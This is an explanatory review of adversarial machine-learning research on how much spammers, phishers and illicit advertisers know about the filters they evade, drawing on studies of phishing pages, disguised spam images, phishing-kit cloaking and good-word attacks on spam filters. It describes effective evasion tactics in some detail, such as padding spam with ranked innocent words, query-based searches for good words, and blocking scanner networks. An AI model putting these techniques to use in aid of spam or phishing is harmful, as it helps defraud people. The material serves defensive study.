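# What attackers must guess about the machine-learning systems they attack

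## What does an attacker need to know about a deployed machine-learning system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data how to make decisions, and of defences against those attacks. Some attackers want to copy a company's model or extract private data from it, and others corrupt the data it learns from. People who send spam, write malware or run phishing sites usually aim for evasion, which means getting a malicious input treated as harmless.

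Much of the research on evasion assumes that the attacker knows a good deal about the target. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the assumptions of academic papers with the answers of 271 people who build AI systems, and concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker". In practice, attackers tend to see very little of the target system and have to guess the rest.

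### One email, one filter

A spam filter might receive an email that promises a free gift card and links to a website registered last week. The filter first preprocesses the message, putting it into a standard form by decoding attachments and stripping out formatting. It then measures features, the properties of an input that the filter uses to decide, such as whether a certain word occurs. A model, the part of the filter that learned from past mail, turns the features into a score, which here is higher for more suspicious messages. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter blocks the message, moves it to the spam folder or passes it to a person.

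The model is only one component of the target system, and some inputs never reach a model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academics and industry practitioners, gives the example of network intrusion detectors. These typically divert traffic that matches a known attack signature into a separate channel with no machine learning.

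Suppose the filter's model simply adds up weighted features, and the system blocks anything that scores 3 or more.

| Feature | Weight | Value in this email | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the word "free" | +1.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Links to a recently registered website | +2.5 | 1 | +2.5 |
| Sender has never written to this recipient | +1.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Number of workplace words ("agenda", "minutes") | −0.5 each | 0 | 0 |

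The email scores 5.0 and the filter blocks it. A sender who knows nothing about the filter might correct the spelling, alter the picture or send the message at another hour, but none of this would change the score.

Knowing the features helps a great deal. The sender can then use common sense to guess which way each one moves the score (less "free" and more office talk should lower it), but not by how much. Dropping "free" lowers the score to 3.5, which is still too high, and the sender may then remove the website, which the email exists to advertise.

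A sender who knows the weights can see that five workplace words would offset the new website's effect on the score, and can keep the website and add those words. Gradient-based attacks apply the same idea more generally, calculating which small changes to an input most alter the score. In a model that only adds up weights, the gradient is the list of weights, but in a neural network it differs from input to input, and the attacker needs the model itself or a good imitation to calculate it.

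A sender who knows the threshold knows when to stop changing the email. Without "free" and with two workplace words, the email scores 2.5 and gets through; with only one workplace word, it would score exactly 3.0 and fail. A sender who doesn't know the threshold can add twenty workplace words instead, which lowers the score to −6.5 and also gets the email through. Such padding is a form of mimicry, which means changing a malicious input so that its features resemble those of a harmless one. In this toy case, overdoing the mimicry makes up for not knowing the weights or the threshold, but the email may no longer persuade anyone to click.

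### What can be missing

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, lists four things an attacker may or may not know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm (including the objective it optimises in training) and the trained parameters, which are the weights in the toy filter. Because the weights come from the training data, an attacker with a similar collection of mail could work out similar weights. An earlier list, in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), also includes feedback from the deployed classifier, such as the labels it gave to some samples.

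Neither list has a separate entry for the threshold, and neither covers the parts of the system beyond the model. Apruzzese and colleagues want the inventory to cover every component of the system. They consider an attacker who knows a model perfectly but knows nothing about its preprocessing to have only limited knowledge of the target. Unknown components could also include blocklists, hand-written rules, other models and human reviewers. Facebook's layered spam defence combines most of these.

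The attacker may not even know that a model is there. If a spammer's mail disappears, the cause could be a learned score or a list of banned servers, and rewording the mail won't get it past the list. Finding out which of these gaps in knowledge hinders an attacker most takes an experiment, and Šrndić and Laskov ran one in 2014 on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files.

### Four ways to fill a gap

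An attacker's easiest option is an educated guess, which relies on general knowledge of the field and no observation of the target. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack by Zheng and colleagues on commercial speech-recognition services that the attackers could neither inspect nor query. Zheng's group reasoned that a product for turning natural speech into text should respond to sound that resembles natural spoken commands, so they made their malicious audio resemble such commands.

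Attackers can also infer details of a system from public information. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, describe a reconnaissance stage in which attackers search a company's technical blogs, research papers and public software. When Microsoft's own security testers attacked a machine-learning service on its Azure cloud, they began with the company's publications on model architectures. They then used valid accounts to reach the training data and the model file, which left them little to infer. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, note that some details of an image classifier are easy to guess because so many start from networks trained on one public dataset, ImageNet.

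A third option is a stand-in model, called a surrogate model in the literature, which the attacker trains or obtains to imitate the target. The attacker can see everything inside the stand-in, so they work out an attack on it and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the real target. Training a stand-in still requires the attacker to choose features, data and an algorithm, and without other information each choice is an educated guess. For example, a spammer attacking the toy filter could estimate their own weights from a large collection of mail, but would first have to guess which properties of an email to measure.

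The last way is through query access, the ability to submit inputs to the target and see its answers before or during the attack. If the toy filter returned its scores, a sender who knew the features would need only a few test messages to find their weights. Removing "free", for example, would lower the score from 5.0 to 3.5, showing that the word's weight is 1.5. If the filter showed only whether it delivered a message, the sender could add workplace words one at a time and find that the fifth gets the original email through. That takes more messages and reveals less. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, list time, service charges and the risk of exposure as drawbacks of each query. A no-feedback attack is one prepared without any answer from the target, even if it uses guesses, public facts or stand-ins.

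In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 32.8% of respondents gave third parties query access, letting them both submit inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1% gave them no access of any kind, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the outputs. A further quarter skipped at least one of the relevant questions. As for the number of queries, 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than a hundred, and about as many set no limit. Eight of eleven query-based evasion attacks from the research literature needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a cap in that range, but systems with a higher cap or none are also open to those attacks. The respondents worked on all kinds of AI, and only 13.7% of their companies were in cybersecurity, so the shares for spam filters and malware detectors could be quite different.

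### Open, closed and invisible systems

Apruzzese and colleagues sort systems by what their users can see. An open system has public source code. Their examples are OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, and the language model GPT-2. A closed system is proprietary. Its users can't inspect the code or components, but they can submit inputs and see the outputs. Google Translate is a closed system that is free to use. Others charge a fee or cap the number of queries.

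Most of the people affected by an invisible system cannot see even its output. Administrators can see and configure the system, and for them it may be open or closed. Employees, customers and attackers get feedback that is late, indirect or mixed with the effects of other systems, if they get any. They may not know whether, when or why the system reacted, or what changed as a result. The commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied is an invisible system. To learn whether it had flagged a phishing page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's security product, fetch the page through it and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist.

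Which category a system falls into depends on who the attacker is and how much effort they make. An email filter is invisible to a spammer who sends a million messages and gets no response. But if the spammer opens a mailbox with the same provider, sends it a test message and checks the spam folder, the filter becomes much more visible, at least if it treats that mailbox like everyone else's.

### Why "black box" does not settle the matter

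Most of the literature calls an attacker white-box if they know everything about the system, black-box if they know nothing, and grey-box if they know something in between. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers use these terms for very different attackers. For example, they collected two definitions of a black-box attacker from work on image classifiers. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) describes one who has no knowledge of the target model and no substitute data, and can only query it. The black-box attacker of Suya and colleagues can also query the target, but starts with trained local models for the same task.

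Not all black-box attackers can query the system they attack. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) rule out queries because a query could set off an alarm. Their attacker assumes only that the detector uses deep learning. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) uses "black-box" only for attackers who can query the system and calls those who cannot "blind".

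The black-box attacker in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) knows the features but not the training data or the type of classifier. Knowing the features tells the attacker little about an image classifier, since everyone knows that a picture consists of pixels, but it would reveal a lot about a spam filter, as the toy example shows.

It is also often unclear whether "the box" means the model or the whole system around it. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop the "box" terms and have researchers state, for each component, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero. A success rate against a "black box" means little unless readers know whether the attacker could query it and what knowledge or resources they started with.

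### The claim that attackers guess

Apruzzese and colleagues write that in the few recorded accounts of failures in real-world use, naive attackers broke machine-learning systems by guessing, "either indiscriminately or by some coarse heuristic". They also call guessing "a crucial part of a real attack" in their discussion of a contest in evading phishing detectors.

The two sources cited for the first statement don't support it very firmly. In one of them, Tidjon and Khomh classified the tactics in 89 "real-world" attack scenarios, but they did not set out to measure guessing. Fourteen of the scenarios are academic papers, including standard laboratory work on adversarial examples. Sixty came from a keyword search of the AI Incident Database, a collection of mostly press reports. The search results included a military drone in Libya and the theft of $50 million in the DAO hack, and in neither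 case did someone fool a classifier. Only 13 of the sixty contained any recognised attack technique, and those 13 described eight distinct incidents.

The remaining 15 scenarios come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It includes both crimes and tests. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), from CTID, a research centre within MITRE, describes a batch of new case studies as based on real attacks or "realistic red teaming exercises", in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Raff and colleagues reviewed the ATLAS cases and some well-known papers and found that many were not malicious acts against a working organisation. But their selection is also biased, because they left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.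 Crude guessing is most likely to turn up in such cases.

The record has also grown since 2022. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than twenty new case studies from the latest phase of work, with wider coverage of language models and AI agents.

A simple method is not enough to show that an attacker guessed. A phisher who blurs a company's logo may have had a hunch about image recognition, or may have tried forty versions against a purchased copy of the detector and kept the one that worked. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to tell from a sample whether an educated guess or a calculation produced it. Wasted or failed effort is better evidence of guessing, such as changes to things the system ignores, padding far beyond what the threshold requires (twenty workplace words in the toy email,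 for example), or many different variants, most of which the filter stops. Evidence against guessing would include test submissions logged before a campaign, a stolen model, or edits that stop just short of an unpublished threshold, such as exactly two workplace words in message after message.

Incident records can make attackers look either less or more informed than they are, because they omit both well-informed attackers whom nobody noticed and the many clumsy attempts that filters stop and nobody reports. Experiments offer a separate check. If attacks made without feedback hardly ever succeed against deployed systems, attackers who succeed regularly presumably have some source of information.

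## What have attackers been caught doing?

Spammers and phishers have to put their work where victims can see it, so researchers can collect it and look for signs of how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues did this with one month of logs from the commercial phishing detector described above as the example of an invisible system.

### A month of uncertain phishing pages

The detector scores how likely each page is to be phishing by combining several image classifiers, which match logos to companies, compare the page's look with known sites and find input forms. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and passes the uncertain ones to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those linked to the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, it marked 9,174 as uncertain.

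Two researchers looked through screenshots of pages the detector was uncertain about for possible adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone altered to make a model get them wrong. They stopped when they had found 100, which took about 4,600 pages, so only about 2% looked like possible evasion. The rest were just very different from the detector's training data. Some showed a company's new logo, for example, and others had the shifting backgrounds typical of Netflix. A phisher may therefore confuse a detector simply by copying a design that its training data doesn't yet include.

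| Tactic | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because a page can show several tactics. For example, six pages had neither a logo nor a company name.

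For decades, phishers have used tricks such as cropping, masking, stretching and blurring to make text in images harder for software to read. Someone who blurs a logo today only needs to guess that some program will try to read the page. They don't need to know that this detector has a logo classifier, or even that it uses machine learning. The same is true of whoever wrote "Passwrd" on a login form.

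### What the sample leaves out

All 100 pages come from the uncertain middle of the detector's score range. Pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless never reached the analysts, and the most successful attacks would be among them, whether the attackers guessed or computed their changes. Pages that it confidently blocked are also missing, so the sample can't show how often blurring a logo works.

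Choosing pages by eye also favours crude tactics, because gradient-based attacks on images often change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The reviewers may also have seen evasion where there was none. For example, a blurry logo could come from a phisher who enlarged a small picture without thinking about detectors.

Apruzzese and colleagues write that the only way to be certain whether an attacker used gradients would be to ask the attacker, although digital forensics might help one day. Their conclusion rests largely on the argument that simple tactics work, so a sensible attacker would prefer them to heavier computation.

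That seems plausible, but computing time may not be what deters attackers. The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that optimising an adversarial example "is not the expensive part". He thinks the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature. If so, cost would deter attackers less once somebody built such a tool and sold it to others.

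### Disguised advertising images

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), a study of spam images on Chinese social media, avoids some of these problems because the researchers searched for evasive images themselves instead of relying on a detector's uncertain cases. They collected 4,042,698 images between March and August 2018 from the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. Both sites ban explicit pictures, but advertisers of pornographic apps, gambling sites and other illicit products post them in disguise.

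The researchers' search tool first looked for images with text or a QR code, since an advertisement has to tell people where to go. It then located any people in each image and checked those regions separately for explicit content. An advertiser can't hide everything without losing the audience, so at least one region should be fairly clear. Finally, it ran the image through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept it if at least one failed to flag it, which left 4,353 images.

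| Tactic | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changing the colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Adding a texture, such as brick | 132 | 3.0% |
| Making the picture semi-transparent and overlaying it on another | 46 | 1.0% |

Some 816 images combined at least three of these.

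Each of the four detectors caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures exaggerate the advertisers' success, because the tool had already discarded every image that all four detectors caught. The advertisers also had to get past the platforms' own defences, which may have worked differently. All the images had stayed online long enough for a crawler to find them. But by 30 August Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that posted them, whereas 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

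To test the tactics, Yuan and colleagues applied five of them at four settings each to 250 undisguised images and ran Google's and Yahoo's detectors on the results. A little noise worked well, and more noise added little. Blurring and transparency needed stronger settings. Rotating an image helped at 45 or 135 degrees but hardly at all at 90 or 180. Green images were the hardest to detect and red ones the easiest, probably because both detectors rely on skin colour. An advertiser who has heard only that rotation works could choose 90 degrees and gain little, and would find a better angle only by luck or testing.

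The largest campaign used 1,325 images from 1,314 accounts. 1,238 of the images were variants of a single picture, with different kinds of noise, blur, covering, transparency and colour. The advertisers may have posted many variants because they didn't know which would survive, or because they knew that the platform removes copies of pictures it has already caught, so the variety alone doesn't prove that they were guessing.

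ZBar, an open-source scanning program, could not read 595 of 1,430 QR codes that still worked in WeChat, the app that customers were likely to use. The advertisers could easily have tested their codes in both programs before posting them, using only a phone and a computer.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for computed attacks by searching for high-quality images that got past all four detectors with almost invisible changes. They found none, even among images without advertising. To check that their search tool could recognise such images, they made 200 with a gradient-based method aimed at Yahoo's model. The model classified all 200 as harmless, and the search tool flagged 196.

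This is better evidence than the phishing study that attackers don't use computed attacks, because the researchers tested whether they would have noticed one. Advertisers could have computed them, since Yahoo had published its model in 2017 and anyone could calculate gradients on it. But the search covered only nearly invisible changes. Advertisers don't need to keep the noise invisible, and Yuan and colleagues did not test whether any of the 2,130 noisy images contained calculated noise. The practice may also be rarer where the rules are looser, since a small check of popular tweets found six such images among 80,000.

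### A guess, a search or a calculation?

One large study suggests that some phishers adjust their pages to fall just below a detector's threshold. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, using addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which pools reports from security companies, banks and internet providers. They tested the pages on seven detectors from the research literature that compare a page's logo or whole appearance with those of known brands.

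Six of the detectors missed an average of 38.6% of the 312,355 pages that imitated brands the models had learned. Many of the misses had little to do with the attackers' skill. When the researchers added newer logos to the reference list, one detector, Phishpedia, caught 88.0% of the pages, up from 74.5%.

Ji and colleagues examined 1,000 misses from each of the six detectors. In 736 of Phishpedia's misses, the logo or page differed visibly from the original. They labelled the largest group, 194 pages, "outdated", and another 88 had no logo. Other logos looked much like the real ones but fell below the threshold for a match. The researchers thought this might be a sign of deliberate manipulation. Edits that put a logo just below the threshold would be evidence that attackers weren't guessing, but the study's numbers don't clearly show such a pattern.

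Phishpedia counts a logo as a match at a similarity of 0.83 or higher. Of 206 missed logos that looked right, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83, a wide band roughly where an imperfect copy might fall anyway. For another detector, PhishZoo, the band runs from 0 to the threshold of 40.

The cluster is much tighter for EMD, which compares whole screenshots. About 64% of its sampled misses lay within 0.01 of the threshold. But EMD missed more than two-thirds of the phishing pages in the test, so this band would contain over 40% of all the phishing pages in the test. It is more likely that EMD gives most web pages similar scores than that so many phishers tuned their pages to an academic detector. A better test would compare the number of pages just below the threshold with the number just above it, because deliberate adjustment should leave an unusual surplus just below.

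Ji and colleagues' experiments suggest why phishers might not bother to compute subtle changes to a logo. The researchers altered the logos on screenshots of real companies' websites and paired the screenshots with lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of these imitations when the logos were unaltered. Removing the logo cut this to 11.4%, blurring it to 32.2%, and switching the case of its letters to 35.6%. Subtle computed changes only reduced it to 58.8%. The researchers computed those changes on one model and tried them on others, so an attacker with a copy of Phishpedia might do better. They also didn't test how many victims would still trust a page without a logo.

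A simulation in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) points to the same conclusion. It used a standard collection of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features, to calculate the easiest edits that would get a detected phishing site past four types of model. The median effort was two units for every type, where a change that takes a phisher up to a day counts as one unit. More than 80% of the easiest evasions centred on three surface features. The study didn't observe real phishers, who don't have this exact search to guide them. But if the same few easy edits work against every type of model, a phisher loses little by not knowing the type. Allagan and colleagues also cite an earlier measurement in which the median phishing campaign lasted under 21 hours, leaving little time for elaborate preparation.

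Attackers can also search without calculating gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. Each step depends on a model's answer, but the finished file could look just like one made by a lucky guess. To tell which method was used, an investigator would need the attacker's discarded versions, tools or query records, which a collection of phishing pages doesn't include.

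A lack of evidence can also start to look like a finding as others repeat it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and co-authors as saying there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. It adds that outsiders can't see the model's gradients and that these detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query. Those are good reasons to expect few such attacks, but they don't come from observing attackers.

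### Hiding the page from the scanner

Many phishers try to stop the detector from receiving the phishing page. Their sites show the page only to likely victims, and give everyone else an error message or send them to a harmless site. This is called cloaking. It is easier to interpret than a blurry logo because the instructions for it are in the site's code.

*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for setting up phishing sites, from 2020 to 2023. 600 kits blocked visitors from certain internet addresses, 439 checked what browser or program the visitor claimed to be using, and 312 looked up the visitor's internet provider. One kit turned away anyone whose provider had "University" in its name. To keep a blocklist entry for one address from covering the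 next, 140 kits copied the whole site to a random new path. But 284 kits (21.8%) had no evasion mechanism.

A phisher who relies on cloaking has to guess who runs the scanners, but doesn't need to know anything about features, models or thresholds. Much of the guessing is copied. Ousat and colleagues found an identical set of blocking files in 126 phishing kits and saw no critical changes in the blocking methods over the years. More kits blocked the Tri-County Communications Cooperative, apparently a small internet provider, than any other organisation. Two of its addresses appeared across 440 kits, while 412 kits blocked Google. Hundreds of phishers are unlikely to have picked out this provider independently, so most of them presumably copied the entry.

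Phishers may have compiled some of the blocklists by observing who visited their sites. The owner of a website can see the address of every visitor, including a detector that is otherwise invisible, and some of the kits contained logs of these addresses. A phisher could notice that a new site's first visitors always come from the same few networks, and block those networks next time.

The share of kits that use cloaking varies between collections. *PhishParrot* (2025), which presents a crawler for getting past cloaking, cites an earlier analysis that found it in 96.5% of 2,933 kits. The two studies may have counted different things, and Ousat and colleagues warn that their collection may be missing more sophisticated kits that went undetected. Cloaking still hampers scanners. In a two-week trial described in *TraceScope* (2026), 18 of 71 live links (46 phishing, 25 harmless) blocked the crawlers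 of the systems being compared.

Copying could also explain some patterns in phishing emails. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, counted ten ways of disguising the body of a message in 386 verified phishing emails. Some pairs appeared together significantly often, such as putting text inside an image and misusing the format that lets one email carry several versions of its content. Dalmiere and colleagues regard this as strategic layering, which it could be, but senders using the same template would also produce the same pairs without having a strategy.

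Defences can miss scam sites that were not designed to evade them. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) ran their own scam detector on a live stream of web addresses from 1 to 28 October 2026 and found 4,042 new scam sites. Each of the four popular anti-scam blocklists they checked had missed at least 71% of these. But the sites covered 17 kinds of scam, and Kaur and colleagues note that automated defences have mostly concentrated on pages that steal passwords. A site that offers fake jobs or investments might stay off a blocklist because nobody was looking for it, without any effort or guesswork by its owner.

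### What incident databases count

Before turning to the phishing logs, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which in August 2022 held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Those are researchers' terms, and a journalist writing about spam that beat a filter might use neither. Most evasion also never makes the news. Yuan and colleagues found more than twice as many evasive images on two Chinese platforms alone as there were reports of any kind in the whole database. The low count reflects how seldom people report evasion in these words, and can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

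Studies that combine several databases have the opposite problem, because they mix crimes with researchers' demonstrations. Tidjon and Khomh examined 89 scenarios, including some from academic papers and authorised tests. They found that convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition, were among the most targeted models, but this may largely reflect what academics like to attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used image data, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

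The imbalance is clear in a later study by a group that includes both Tidjon and Khomh, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem et al., 2025). Of the 93 threats it lists, 26 come from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. Foundjem and colleagues include gradient-based attacks among the tactics they call dominant, but since nearly 60% of the threats come from papers, this is weak evidence that criminals use gradients. The sorting isn't always reliable either. The group used a language model to extract tactics from more than 300 articles, and they wrongly give GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional network.

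They also describe the 26 ATLAS entries as real-world incidents, although some ATLAS cases are authorised tests. The catalogue's growth since 2022 depends on which cases companies and researchers choose to submit and how broadly MITRE defines the subject, so it doesn't measure a rise in crime.

Researchers who demonstrate an attack normally explain what they knew about the system, how many queries they made and which model they used as a stand-in. Criminals have no reason to publish this, and a company that catches them may not want to advertise the weakness they found. A count of how many criminals guessed would have to leave out the researchers' demonstrations, which make up most of the cases with a detailed account of the method.

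## How much does testing the target add to an educated guess?

Researchers who collect phishing pages and spam images after an attack can rarely tell whether anyone tested them first. In an experiment, researchers decide what the attacker sees, so they can attack the same filter with and without seeing its answers and compare the effort. The most detailed such comparison is more than twenty years old and used spam filters that add up word weights, like the toy filter above.

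Spammers at the time were padding their messages with innocent words, and filter companies disagreed about whether this worked. Graham-Cumming pointed out in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that each company's opinion favored its own product. Two companies whose filters didn't rely on word statistics said padding fooled the filters that did, while a company that sold a statistical filter said padding had little effect.

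Graham-Cumming, who worked on a statistical filter called POPFile, tried two attacks on it in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message without any feedback, and POPFile let through 0.04% of the altered messages. In the second, he also put a remote image in each message so he could see which ones had arrived, and he trained a second filter on the words that worked. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. He considered this attack impractical. An email program that doesn't load remote images would also cut off the feedback.

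In the same year, Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* tested the educated guess, which falls between adding random words and using feedback. They padded one short advertisement with either random dictionary words or common English words, making 1,000 variants of each kind at each length. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes accepted 943 of the common-word variants as legitimate and none of the dictionary-word variants, most of which it marked "unsure". Even with 400 dictionary words, only 858 variants got through. But a different filter, CRM114, caught every variant of both kinds, and the common words tended to make its score worse for the spammer.

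A spammer who made the better guess would therefore have got past one filter nearly every time and never past the other, and could not have known in advance which would happen. But the test used only one message, which had very little of the header information that real filters rely on heavily.

### Which words look innocent?

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) used a much larger collection of real messages, which volunteers had received on Hotmail and labelled as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 of these messages and tested them on 10,000 later ones received by other users. The filters used almost 290,000 features, mainly words but also properties of the message headers.

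One was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time. It calculates each word's weight separately, as the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word equally common in both has a weight of zero, and a word more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight. The filter is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently, which lets it add up the weights.

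The other was a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression. It adds up weights too, but training adjusts them all together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. (The 10% is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the volunteers' labels were wrong.)

To compare the two, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. If a spammer's words average −0.01 each, for example, the spammer needs 100 of them.

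Lowd and Meek first tried adding random dictionary words, which made messages look more like spam to the filters. On average, 132 of these words would raise a message's naive Bayes score by 1, enough to put the median blocked message twice as far above the threshold. With the maximum entropy filter, the same effect would take 555 words. Their explanation is that so many spammers had already added random words that such words had become a sign of spam.

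The next guess was to use the most frequent words in ordinary English. Since a spammer would have trouble getting other people's legitimate mail, Lowd and Meek took their word frequencies from four public sources. Finally, they ranked the words in each source by their frequency relative to that in a public archive of spam. This is close to how naive Bayes calculates its weights, and a spammer with the filter's own training mail could use it to reproduce the weights exactly.

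| Source of the words | Frequent words: naive Bayes | Frequent words: maximum entropy | Frequent but rare in spam: naive Bayes | Frequent but rare in spam: maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news articles, 1987 | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written British English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken British English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussion posts, 1992 | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

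The table shows how many added words would get the median blocked message through. Frequent words alone helped little. Seven of their eight figures exceed the number of words in the lists, so those seven are extrapolated from the typical weight of a word. Comparing the same sources with spam cut the number needed by about half to more than 90%, even though the news articles were 17 years older than the spam.

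A spammer without feedback can beat either filter with 150 words or fewer, as Lowd and Meek say, but only if the spammer picks the right source of words. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes, at 112 words, but the worst against maximum entropy, at 735. Usenet posts were the best against maximum entropy, at 149, and the worst against naive Bayes. Without feedback, the spammer can't find out which filter is in use or which source works best against it.

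The spammer could make up for much of this ignorance by adding more words, as with the toy filter. According to the table, about 305 words would have been enough for seven of the eight combinations of source and filter, all except news articles against maximum entropy. Because of the uncertainty, the spammer would add two or three times as many words as necessary.

The guesses might do worse against a personal filter. Graham-Cumming quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who argued in 2002 that the most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of their friends and the terms they use at work, which a spammer can't know. Each volunteer had labelled too few messages for Lowd and Meek to test this, so they trained one filter for everybody.

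### What the filter's answers add

Lowd and Meek then let the spammer test messages against the filter, which in practice would mean having a mailbox behind it. The spammer could see whether the filter labelled a message as spam, but not the message's score.

That is enough to find good words. The spammer starts with a message that gets through and changes it one word at a time to resemble one that doesn't, until a single change gets it blocked. The spammer then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to this barely blocked message. Any word that gets it delivered must have a negative weight. A longer version of the attack also finds the strongest good words by checking which ones can outweigh a word that looks like spam.

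| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, with the best source for each filter | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Finds words that work | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Finds the strongest words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Against naive Bayes, about 3,000 queries roughly halved the number of words needed, and another 59,000 halved it again. Against maximum entropy, the first 4,000 or so saved 129 words and the next 65,000 saved only 11. The maximum entropy filter got its accuracy partly from a few very strong features, the strongest of which supplied nearly two-thirds of what the median blocked message needed to get through. Guesses based on ordinary English mostly missed these features but testing found them, so this filter was harder than naive Bayes to beat by guessing and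 easier to beat by testing.

The table understates how much feedback helps a spammer who has guessed badly. Someone who had chosen news articles against the maximum entropy filter would need 20 words instead of 735. Much of that gain should take very few queries. Lowd and Meek's averages imply that if a spammer made four versions of a typical blocked message, each padded with 150 words from a different one of the four ranked lists, at least one version would get past either filter. Lowd and Meek didn't try this, but they suggested using a ranked list to decide which words to test first.

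Whether thousands of queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. This comparison does not account for the risk that the test messages attract attention.

Making the filter harder to probe helped only a little. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They also considered having the filter give some wrong answers on purpose. A spammer could get around this by repeating each test and averaging the results, and the filter would make more mistakes with everyone's mail.

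### Retraining makes word lists go stale

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. They padded the spam in half of their test mail with words found by querying, adding just enough to get each message through where they could. They then retrained both filters on the results and tested them on the other half.

Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% or 87% less spam when it was padded, depending on the word list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had ordinary spam before the attack, and in most cases slightly more.

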